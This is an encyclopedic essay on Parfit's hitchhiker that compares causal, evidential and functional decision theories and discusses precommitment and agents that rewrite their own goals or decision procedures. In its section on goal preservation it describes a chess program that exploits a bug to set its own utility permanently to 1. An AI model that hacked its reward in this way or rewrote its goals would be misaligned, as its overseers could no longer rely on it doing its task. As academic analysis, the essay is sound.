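# Parfit's hitchhiker and self-modification: whether a predictable agent must change itself to keep its promises

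## The hitchhiker, the driver and the decision theories they test

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. A traveller is stuck in a desert with no money on him. A driver stops and offers to take him to safety if he will pay her once they arrive. She has no way to make him pay, but she can tell whether he will. The traveller cares only about himself, and once he is safe he will gain nothing by paying. The driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there, so he ends up much worse off than a traveller who would have paid.

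The difficulty comes from the order of events. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* defines the problem as one in which an agent must give something up later in order to get something earlier. When payment is due, the traveller already has what the payment was for.

The traveller would do better with different goals or a different way of deciding. If he could change himself before the driver arrived, he would seem to have a good reason to do it. Philosophers call such a deliberate change self-modification, and they disagree about whether the traveller needs it. Some hold that a selfish agent can escape the desert only by changing itself. Others hold that there is a way of deciding that leads a selfish agent to pay the driver, so an agent that decides this way doesn't need to change.

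### Parfit's transparent traveller

The story first appears a few pages into the opening chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go as well as possible for him. He wanted to know whether pursuing this aim could cause a person to achieve it less well.

A thief who steals whenever he thinks nobody will catch him may misjudge and go to prison, but the fault lies in his own incompetence. Parfit was interested in a person who makes no such mistakes and still loses out because of the kind of person he is. This person, whom he called "never self-denying", may often act out of love or on a passing desire, but he never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

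Parfit's opening example was Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works herself into exhaustion and depression, yet she would be even unhappier if she cared less, because the work would bore her. The example succeeds only if happiness is what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a good life consists in fulfilling one's desires can answer that Kate is getting what she most wants. Parfit therefore added the desert case, which does not depend on hedonism.

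Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, where he keeps his money. He is transparent, meaning that others can tell what he will do, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he tries to lie. He also knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him than keeping it, so he knows that he would keep it. The stranger can tell this too, and leaves him in the desert.

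Parfit argues that the traveller cannot get home just by deciding to keep the promise, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide to pay, the traveller must believe that he will at some point act against his own interest, and so that he is not someone who is "never self-denying". Parfit also assumes that the traveller would believe this only if it were true. A traveller who can sincerely promise to pay therefore already differs from the man in the story, who is never self-denying.

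Parfit concludes that it would be better for the traveller to be trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him. His solution is for the traveller to acquire that disposition if he can. Parfit assumes that paying once the traveller is home would not serve the traveller's interests, and on the Self-interest Theory the payment is irrational.

### A dying traveller and a driver who reads faces

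Twenty-five years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, retold the story in a blog post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009). In his version, the traveller is running out of water and close to death. Traveller and driver are both perfectly selfish and perfectly rational by the standards of game theory. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny involuntary facial movements. He asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine when they reach town. The traveller says yes, but the driver tells him that he is lying and drives off.

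Parfit's traveller is transparent because he cannot help blushing, whereas Yudkowsky's driver is skilled enough to read almost anyone. Yudkowsky also gave the driver an ordinary commercial motive. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later telling in an online encyclopedia, sets the price at $1,000 and has the driver ask for an honest answer because he does not want the bother of suing in a small claims court. He may also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller has really thought through what he will do in town, and watch the traveller's face as he answers. This closes an obvious loophole, in which the traveller sincerely intends to pay during the interview but changes his mind later.

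Decision theorists now usually work with a numerical version of the problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the price at $1,000 and count death in the desert as a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. Their driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The dollar amounts represent everything the traveller cares about, including any guilt he would feel about cheating his rescuer. This matters because most readers would pay out of decency, and the problem is about what an agent should do when decency doesn't motivate it.

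Parfit asked which disposition self-interest recommends, and he treated the question of whether to pay as settled. Yudkowsky and Soares reopen that question. They ask whether the agent, once she has reached the city, should go to the cash machine and pay the driver, and they think that paying is rational even for someone perfectly selfish.

Lowering the driver's accuracy from 100% to 99% helps make their question a real one. If the driver never errs, nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches town, so the refuser's choice there is purely hypothetical. With a 1% error rate, a few refusers do reach town, where they have $1,000 in the bank and must decide whether to pay.

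### Three ways of choosing

Whether the traveller pays depends on how he decides. On all the main decision theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent acted that way, then adding up the results. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theories disagree about how to understand the "if".

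An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers what its act would cause from now on and holds fixed whatever the act cannot physically influence, including the entire past. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) informally states the rule as taking actions "which you expect to have a positive physical effect on the world."

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act as news about the world. The agent takes everything it has already observed, supposes that it has also acted in a certain way, and asks how good the world would then probably be. It chooses the act that would be the best news. Often CDT recommends the same act. Taking an umbrella, for example, is good news just because umbrellas keep people dry. The two theories can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

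A third family starts from the agent's decision procedure, the rule that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. An agent of this kind compares the different outputs that its procedure might give, and it counts in favour of an output everything good that depends on it. If somebody has accurately worked out what the procedure will do, then her forecast depends on the output too, even though she made it earlier. "Timeless procedures" is a convenient name for the whole family, which has three main members:

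- Timeless decision theory (TDT) is the theory of Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which represents the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also be going on elsewhere, for instance in the head of someone predicting the agent.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Its agent does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it observes something. It acts on the policy that is best overall, a policy being a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.
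- Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Their agent asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?"

The standard case for telling these theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, her predictions are right 99% of the time.

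An EDT agent takes only box B. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is evidence that box B is empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already finished her work, so nothing the agent does now can move money in or out of box B. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Each step of this reasoning is hard to fault, but the people who follow it nearly always go home with $1,000.

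Agents that use timeless decision procedures take one box, because they regard the forecast and the act as depending on the same output of their procedure. The question remains unsettled. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured one.

### Why the traveller refuses once he is in town

Suppose the driver has made one of her rare mistakes and a CDT traveller is standing in town. She has already driven him there, and refusing to pay cannot send him back to the desert, so his choice affects only who ends up with the $1,000. He refuses because, counting survival as worth $1,000,000, he gets $999,000 if he pays and the full $1,000,000 if he doesn't.

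The EDT traveller also refuses to pay, even though EDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem. In that problem box B is closed, so the agent's choice is evidence about what is inside. The traveller in town already knows that the driver rescued him, so learning that he will pay would tell him only that he is about to be $1,000 poorer. He therefore makes the same comparison as the CDT traveller, $999,000 if he pays against $1,000,000 if he refuses.

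In the hitchhiker problem, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that these agents are clever enough to know what they would do on arrival. So neither can honestly say that he will pay, and if either says it anyway, the driver almost always detects the lie and leaves him to die.

To calculate this loss, we need to specify the driver's accuracy more fully. A 99% success rate at catching lies doesn't determine how often she disbelieves an honest man. We assume she makes both errors equally often, so a traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability 0.99 and one who would refuse gets a lift with probability 0.01. We value survival at $1,000,000 and death at $0.

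| | If the driver takes him | If she leaves him | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller who would pay | $999,000 | $0 | 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 |
| Traveller who would refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

The payer is better off by $979,010 on average. He gains 98 percentage points of survival, worth $980,000, and gives up an expected payment of $990. Of 10,000 payers, 9,900 would reach town and 100 would die because of the driver's errors. Only 100 of 10,000 refusers would survive, each $1,000 richer than a surviving payer.

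The dispute is about whether to compare the payoffs in this table within each column or between whole rows. Within a column, refusing is never worse, because it leaves a traveller who gets a lift $1,000 better off and makes no difference to one who does not. CDT and EDT travellers in town take the lift as given, so they consider only one column and refuse. Comparing rows lets the driver's behaviour vary with what the traveller would do, and paying is then better by a factor of nearly a hundred. An agent with a timeless procedure still compares the rows when it is in town, so it pays.

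### Newcomb's problem with the lid off

A variant of Newcomb's problem seems to raise the same difficulty as the hitchhiker's case without a promise or a threat of death. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk on choice in a deterministic world, Drescher (2009) describes a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box B. If the simulated agent takes only box B, the predictor puts the million in the real one. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty. The real agent then walks in and sees what is there.

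A CDT agent that sees the million in box B takes both boxes, for the same reason as before. An EDT agent now does too, because it can see that box B is full and its choice gives it no further evidence about that. The predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent almost always find box B empty. EDT therefore loses the advantage it had in the original problem, where the agent couldn't see inside box B.

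Yudkowsky and Soares call taking one box here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and this is easy to check. A full box corresponds to a lift into town, and leaving the visible $1,000 corresponds to paying. If anyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000 in box A, the possible outcomes are $1,000,000 (full box, leaves the thousand), $1,001,000 (full box, takes both) and $1,000 (empty box). Subtracting $1,000 from each gives the desert payoffs of $999,000, $1,000,000 and $0. The expected values shift by the same amount. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent disposed to leave the thousand expects $990,010 and an agent disposed to take both expects $11,000, against $989,010 and $10,000 for the two travellers. Subtracting a constant from every outcome cannot change which choice is better, so a theory that depends only on outcomes and how they depend on the agent has to treat the cases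 alike.

The match holds because the predictor's decision depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, much as the driver's depends only on what the traveller would do in town. Yudkowsky's 2009 post mentions a stricter variant from Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which box B is full only if the agent would take it alone whether it looked full or empty. The hitchhiker problem has no counterpart to this variant, because a traveller who gets no lift has nothing to turn down.

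People react differently to the two problems. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many find it rational to pay the driver, while the most common view about the transparent boxes is that one should take both. Drescher, who thinks the agent should leave the $1,000, concedes that this is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to presentation, because the box problem draws attention to money in plain sight, while the hitchhiker problem draws attention to a death in the desert. They add that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who has just saved your life.

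That moral element probably explains more than they allow. The problem stipulates that the traveller feels no gratitude beyond what the dollar figures include, but readers can't switch off their own so easily, and their sense that he ought to pay may only reflect the belief that decent people pay their debts. If so, it is weak evidence for a theory of selfish rationality. The equivalence also favours neither side. Someone confident about paying the driver has a reason to leave the visible $1,000 behind, but someone confident about taking both boxes has an equally good reason to think that the traveller should keep his money once in town.

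## Changing goals, changing rules and binding oneself

A traveller who would refuse to pay in town can't get a lift by promising more emphatically. He first has to change something so that he will pay when he gets there. He could change his circumstances, by arranging a penalty that makes refusing worse for him than paying. He could change his goals, by coming to care about keeping promises for its own sake. Or he could go on caring only about himself and change his decision procedure, by adopting a rule of keeping any promise that it benefited him to make.

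Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes how an agent can commit its later self, with examples of changing goals, changing rules and binding oneself. The agent might leave money in escrow with a third party who releases it only on agreed terms, or announce its plans in public. If it has access to its own motives or decision algorithm, it might rewrite them. It might also simply decide to be a consistent person and make the effort to become one. Parfit's traveller can't take this last option, because he knows that he would keep the money.

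### A penalty for refusing

Suppose the traveller signs a contract under which he forfeits $5,000 if he reaches town and doesn't pay the driver. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, he now gets $995,000 by refusing and $999,000 by paying, so even a CDT agent pays. Andreou notes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that devices of this kind work by altering the choice situation or the incentives. The traveller is as selfish as before and decides in the same way.

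With a contract, the driver has to check that it is sound and that the traveller dislikes losing money, but she doesn't have to judge from his face whether he will pay. However, there is no notary in the desert, and most of the other obvious ways for the traveller to bind himself also fail because the driver can't enforce the bargain.

Where such devices exist, they have drawbacks. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, explains these with the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail home past the Sirens but expects their song to make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any new orders. Such precommitment uses resources, since somebody usually has to pay for the device or hire an agent to carry out the instructions. It also takes away freedom, because other people now make the choice. Finally, it is inflexible, since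 Ulysses can't untie himself if the crew mutinies.

The contract in the desert could go wrong in the same way. If the driver robbed the traveller on the road, the traveller would still forfeit $5,000 for refusing to pay her. A better contract would make an exception for robbery, but nobody can write exceptions for events they didn't foresee.

### A new goal

Now suppose there is no contract, but the traveller comes to care about keeping his word, so that breaking a promise is as bad for him as losing $5,000. Once in town, he is better off paying, as he was with the contract, so he pays without any change in how he decides. This is true whether he follows CDT or EDT.

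The driver's task is harder. She must see that he cares enough about keeping his word to give up $1,000 for it, and that he will still care when they reach town. A traveller who minded breaking a promise only as much as losing $500 would refuse to pay.

Parfit points out that a self-interested person may do best by seeming trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Others would then make agreements with him, and he could break his promises whenever nobody would find out. Parfit sets this possibility aside by assuming that everyone is transparent, perhaps because somebody has invented a cheap and accurate lie detector. Without that assumption, the argument gives a self-interested person more reason to seem trustworthy than to become trustworthy.

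Acquiring the new goal takes time. Parfit mentions forming habits, changing one's work, reading certain books and having children, all of which are too slow for a man who is running out of water. An ordinary person would have to have changed before his car broke down. A program that can edit its own goals could perhaps change them while the driver waits.

By his original selfish standard, being a payer is worth $979,010 more on average than being a refuser. If he can adopt the new goal, the change is worth making unless he loses more than that by it in the rest of his life. He will lose something, because he will now keep other promises that he would have done better to break.

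Parfit uses a story about threats to show how a fixed disposition can go wrong. Two transparent people share a desert island. One has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. Killing him would not help the other, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats and letting his master see this. His master then has nothing to gain by threatening him. The change carries a small risk and will very probably end the slavery, so it is in the slave's interest. But one day the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave ignores him and both die.

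Parfit holds that the slave was right to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it over the coconut. A disposition to keep promises carries the same sort of risk, since it may be good on average and still lead to disaster in a case its owner thought unlikely.

### Why self-interest favours becoming trustworthy

Parfit treats the hitchhiker the same way. The Self-interest Theory applies to everything a person can do, including acquiring a disposition. If the traveller can become trustworthy and would be better off that way, it is irrational for him not to do so. Paying the driver is a separate, later act, which the theory still counts as irrational.

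The theory thus favours making oneself into someone who will act irrationally. Parfit argues that this is no contradiction, because the theory gives each person only one substantive aim, that his life go well, and being rational is not another. The disposition that the theory counts as supremely rational would make some people's lives go worse, so they have reason to get rid of it.

He supports this with a case based on Thomas Schelling's work on the strategy of conflict. An armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one. If the man gives up the gold inside, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can report his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and he is soon begging the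 robber to shoot the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to flee.

Almost everyone would agree that the man was rational to take the drug and that what he did under its influence was irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The example shows that a sensible theory can favour causing oneself to act irrationally. It is less helpful for deciding whether paying the driver is irrational, which later writers dispute. Unlike the raving man, the traveller at the cash machine knows what he is doing and can explain why.

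Parfit denies that the theory fails by its own standard when people who follow it end up stranded. He compares it to the advice of a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the advice is not to blame. Likewise, a traveller who stays untrustworthy when he could have changed has failed to do what the theory favours, while one who is unable to change is simply unlucky.

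Parfit uses "motives" to cover both desires and dispositions, so his recommendation doesn't depend on whether the traveller changes his goals or his way of deciding. But he also considers a traveller who can't bring himself to do anything he believes is irrational. This man would have to change his beliefs about rationality, so that he thinks it irrational to do what is worse for oneself *except when keeping a promise*. Parfit suggests that the man might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make him forget the session, because he could hardly keep the belief if he remembered acquiring it only because it was useful.

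The hypnotised traveller still wants his own life to go as well as possible, but the hypnotist has changed the rule the traveller follows to pursue that aim.

### A new rule with the old goal

Some philosophers think that a selfish person can knowingly adopt such a rule. The best-known proposal is David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", from his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Gauthier concludes that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme, even where another act would bring the agent more utility (a number that measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goals). A constrained maximiser keeps his goals but accepts a limit on how he pursues them.

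McClennen observes that this claim is logically independent of Gauthier's account of what makes a scheme fair. One can therefore apply it to Parfit's hitchhiker without first deciding whether $1,000 is a fair price for a lift.

McClennen's own proposal, "resolute choice", starts from the fact that people have to carry out the plans they make. Myopic planners pick the plan with the best outcome without asking whether they will stick to it. Sophisticated planners predict their own later choices and adopt only plans that they expect to complete, which is why they go to the trouble of binding themselves, whether to a mast like Ulysses or by contract. Resolute planners also pick the plan with the best outcome, but they then treat it as settling what they will do later. A myopic traveller sincerely promises to pay without considering whether he will do so when he reaches the cash machine. A sophisticated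 one knows that he would refuse, so he looks for a notary to make the promise binding, while a resolute one promises and then pays because he treats the matter as settled.

According to McClennen, a principle he calls separability keeps sophisticated planners from doing this. It requires an agent partway through a plan to choose exactly as she would if she faced the remaining options with no history behind them. A selfish man choosing between keeping $1,000 and giving it to a stranger would keep it, so separability requires him to keep it even when the stranger has just saved his life in return for a promise to pay. McClennen rejects the principle, though he still holds that outcomes are what matter.

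He illustrates the disadvantage of separability with a game for two players, A and B. A moves first. She can play safe, which gives each player 3, or make an opening move towards cooperation. If she makes the opening move, B can trust her or protect himself. If B protects himself, A's best reply leaves each with 2. If B trusts her, A can either reciprocate, so that each gets 4, or exploit him, so that she gets 5 and he gets 1. Each player can anticipate any conclusion the other reaches.

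Suppose A would exploit B if she got the chance. B foresees this and would protect himself, so A does best to play safe and get 3. If she would reciprocate, B trusts her and she gets 4. B is willing to cooperate, so A loses the extra point because of her own readiness to exploit him. As McClennen puts it, "A's quarrel is with herself". The traveller is in A's position and the driver is in B's, but the stakes are much larger.

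McClennen argues that A has a reason to change her disposition, since it is the only thing standing in her way. He compares this with the standard case against myopic planning. Decision theorists reject myopia because sophisticated planners do better, and they assume that anyone who sees this can reform. Resolute planners do better still, so the same reasoning should lead people from sophisticated to resolute planning. They will then behave *as if* they valued carrying out their plans, but they don't need to value it. They stick to plans because doing so serves the goals they already have.

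A resolute traveller needs no contract, so he avoids any fee for one. If a lawyer charged $50 to guarantee the payment, a traveller who hired her would finish with $998,950, and a resolute traveller would finish with $999,000. The resolute traveller also stays free to respond to events. McClennen's resolute agent holds to a plan only if things turn out as she expected when she adopted it, so she can reconsider if she learns something that bears on the outcomes, as a traveller could if the driver robbed him on the way.

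The saving depends on the driver being able to see that the traveller is resolute, which is a lot to ask. A resolute traveller and a sophisticated one may want exactly the same things, so she has to know how he decides, not just what he values. McClennen's game assumes that she can. Precommitment is pure waste only if the other party can judge a person's character as reliably as a contract. With a driver who is right only 99% of the time, a payer expects $989,010. If she could check a contract with complete certainty, he would be sure of $999,000 less the fee, so he would do better to buy one at any price below $9,990.

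Many decision theorists regard separability as a condition of rational choice and would say that the resolute traveller's plan isn't open to him, because a rational person in town will not carry it out. McClennen answers that intuitions about separability differ and that following it leaves people worse off. That is a good reason to be resolute before the driver decides, but it is less clear what reason it gives the traveller once he is in town and already has the benefit. McClennen also says that a person can have reason to *become* resolute, which is still self-modification.

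### Why an agent usually keeps its goals

The idea that a selfish agent should change its goals goes against an argument Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. He argued that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Someone who wants to finish a novel has reason to refuse a pill that would make him stop caring about it.

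Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent makes two choices at each step. It picks an act in the world, and it picks the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. Whether it changes itself for the worse depends on how it values the future. They compare three kinds of agent:

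- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It can do no better than switch to a function that gives every outcome the top score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, sets its own utility permanently to 1 and loses interest in chess.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts its own later acts as if self-modification would make no difference to them. It is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same, so it may wreck itself by accident.
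- A "realistic" agent judges by its present utility function and also takes into account that its new policy will choose its later acts. The chess program of this kind leaves the bug alone, because it foresees that a version with a fixed score of 1 would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. Every policy it adopts chooses acts that are optimal by its *original* utility function. An agent therefore preserves its goals only if it anticipates how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. The earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. It cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found that his self-rewriting program would alter its goals only after proving the change "useful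 according to the present utility function."

The traveller in the desert meets both conditions. He knows what the new goal would make him do, and he judges it by his present, selfish standard. Yet he should change his goal. A further assumption of the proof explains why. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes next depends on what it has done in the world and not on how it has modified itself. They describe this assumption as mainly technical and say it is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

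The driver violates that assumption. Suppose two travellers say the same words in the same desert, but one has stayed selfish and the other has come to value keeping promises. The proof requires both to have the same chance of a lift, but the promise-keeper is 99 times as likely to get one because the driver responds to the goals themselves. Changing is therefore far better than staying the same, even by the original selfish goal.

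The theorem doesn't cover the desert case, so the case isn't a counterexample to it. The case is also consistent with Schmidhuber's condition, since the change is plainly useful by the traveller's present goals. But in this case, we can't infer that the agent keeps its present goals from the fact that it judges by them. That inference is safe when nobody else can see an agent's goals or when nobody who sees them acts on what they see.

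Goal preservation even helps to make the new goal believable. Once the traveller is in town, the driver has already acted, and he gains nothing further from her reading of him. If he now values keeping promises, he has no reason to turn himself back into a cheat, because that would be bad by his new standard. So the driver needn't fear that he will change his mind at the cash machine, but she should look out for a modification that he has designed to wear off early. By his original goals, the ideal modification would expire just after he paid her, and if she were slightly worse at reading faces, he might be tempted to make it expire just before.

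### Valuing payment and having a rule that pays

It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone pays because of what he values or because of how he decides. Silas Barta discusses this in a blog post, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* In his version of the hitchhiker case, the driver is a superbeing called Omega, which predicts perfectly and asks for a single cent. Only people who would pay survive, so Barta calls the situation a filter.

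Barta offers two explanations of why a survivor pays. The survivor may value Omega's having the money more than keeping it himself, or he may value only his own welfare but have a decision procedure that can get through the filter. Barta calls these explanations "observationally equivalent" but prefers the second, because the first requires assuming that the survivor cares about Omega for its own sake.

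Barta then applies the idea to parents. They might care for their children because they value the children's welfare, or they might be selfish beings whose decision procedures had to survive natural selection. He suggests that behaviour we admire as moral might come from the second source as easily as from the first.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that none of this calls for a new decision theory, because ordinary expected-value reasoning handles every step. The reader argued that natural selection made people bad at lying, good at reading body language and averse to breaking promises. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that he probably means it, and in town he pays because breaking his word would bother him more than losing the money. This is the same solution as adopting a new goal, except that the hitchhiker already has the goal because of evolution.

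Barta's two explanations are equivalent only if we consider the rescuer alone. A case from the discussion separates them by adding a second predictor that never gave anyone a lift. Someone who values giving money to such beings has as much reason to pay this one as to pay Omega. A selfish person with the right procedure gives it nothing, because no rescue ever depended on whether he would pay it.

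The objector's promise-keeper passes this test, since he never promised the second predictor anything. To distinguish him from the selfish agent, we need a driver who accepts a promise of $1,000 and then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the lift. If she drives him to town, the promise-keeper pays her. A selfish agent whose rule is to pay only when the lift depended on his paying keeps the money, since she would have driven him whether or not he was going to pay.

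We could keep refining the goal until it matched the rule in every case. Everitt and colleagues point out that, where self-modification is not possible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to an act if and only if the policy would choose it. No list of the traveller's acts could then prove that he has a new rule rather than a new goal. But a goal constructed this way explains very little, because we have to know what the rule would choose before we can state the goal.

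The goals that people actually acquire are cruder than that. A general attachment to keeping his word would cost a selfish traveller $1,000 with the coin-tossing driver and gain him nothing, whereas under the rule he would pay only drivers whose help depended on it. Given his original goals, he would therefore choose the rule, provided that the driver who finds him can recognise that he follows it as easily as she recognises an honest man.

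## Which agents would choose to replace their own decision procedure

Whether a selfish traveller has good reason to change how he decides depends on how he already decides. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency in decision procedures. A procedure is dynamically inconsistent if an agent using it wants its later self to do one thing but, when the time comes, prefers to do another, even though its goals haven't changed. A procedure is reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one.

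Every dynamically inconsistent procedure is also reflectively inconsistent, because an agent that wants to overrule its later self would like that later self to decide differently. But a procedure can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. For example, a CDT agent might first hear of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of it. It wants to take both and goes on wanting to until it has them, so its preferences never reverse. It may still wish it were the sort of agent that takes one box, because the opaque box would then probably be full.

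Defenders of CDT can admit that they wish they were a different kind of agent. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* quotes a passage in which the philosopher James Joyce imagines two people, Rachel and Irene, facing a version of Newcomb's problem. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene leaves it. Joyce says Rachel should concede that she wishes she were more like Irene, but he denies that this makes her choice a mistake.

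### What the change is worth in the desert

Suppose a CDT traveller can rewrite his decision procedure before the driver arrives. The driver will base her prediction on the new procedure, so the rewrite causally affects her decision, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account. He expects $989,010 if he becomes someone who pays and $10,000 if he remains someone who refuses. He would therefore pay up to $979,010 for the change, even if he owed that fee whether or not she gave him a ride.

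The same reasoning makes the hitchhiker refuse to pay in town, because by then the driver has made the decision that was still to come in the desert. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit, before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction, to taking one box should do so.

Arbital illustrates the reversal with a CDT agent that expects the predictor at 7:30 a.m. At 7:00, the agent might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to threaten to shoot it if it takes box A. If it unexpectedly gets the chance at 8:00, it will pay $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. If it pays $100 each time and box B is empty, it ends up with $800, instead of the $1,000 it would have had without hiring anyone.

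A guard hired to enforce payment would not get the traveller a ride out of the desert if the traveller could dismiss him for $100. Once in town, the traveller would rather lose $100 than $1,000, and the driver would predict this. Rewriting the traveller's own decision procedure works better, because in town he no longer follows CDT and has no wish to go back to it.

### Evidential agents and unwelcome information

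An EDT traveller has the same incentive to change. While he is still waiting in the desert, learning that he will pay would be excellent news, since 99% of payers get a lift. He refuses only once he sees the town, because his choice then no longer gives him evidence about the lift.

An EDT agent can therefore expect to be harmed by accurate information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor knows about the blindfold, the agent is back in the original problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what the boxes contain. A blindfold would not help the traveller, since he could hardly fail to notice that he had been rescued.

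EDT agents can also pay when they shouldn't. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a program that invests in the stock market and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, may send it a message asking for $100 million. He sends it if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains all this.

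An EDT program that receives the message pays. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal and the program loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. The program's willingness to pay only makes it a target whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

The program can calculate this before any message arrives. The figures imply an expected loss of $100.2 million for a program that would pay and $0.6 million for one that would refuse. By its own EDT standard, it should be willing to pay up to $99.6 million to become a program that refuses.

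### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would improve its decision procedure but would stop short of a satisfactory one. They are answering the suggestion that a bad decision procedure does little harm to such an agent, because the agent would notice the fault, adopt something better, and from then on do as well as if it had been designed properly. They consider this suggestion because, if it were right, programmers could leave the choice of a decision procedure to the program.

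Their first example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent is going to play one round against an exact copy of itself, and events unfold in four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
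2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to modify itself.
4. They play.

At step 1, the agent sees that any change it makes now will pass to the copy. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. If it becomes an agent that cooperates with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it changes.

Now suppose the agent missed that chance and has reached step 3. The copy already exists, and the agent can't physically affect it by changing itself. If the copy will cooperate with probability *p*, an agent that becomes a cooperator expects 2*p*, and one that stays as it is expects 2*p* + 1. Staying the same is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent refuses the change. The copy reasons the same way and also refuses, so both defect and each gets 1.

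The agent has the same goals at both steps, and the change on offer is the same. At step 1 it would have sacrificed up to 1 unit to get the change, and at step 3 it would sacrifice up to 1 unit to avoid it. This is because it holds different things fixed when it imagines its alternatives. At step 1 its choice can still affect the copy's behaviour, but by step 3 it can't, so the agent holds that behaviour fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences together with its way of imagining alternatives its "optimization target". They say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time, and that the agent will act to stop the drift if it can.

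### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

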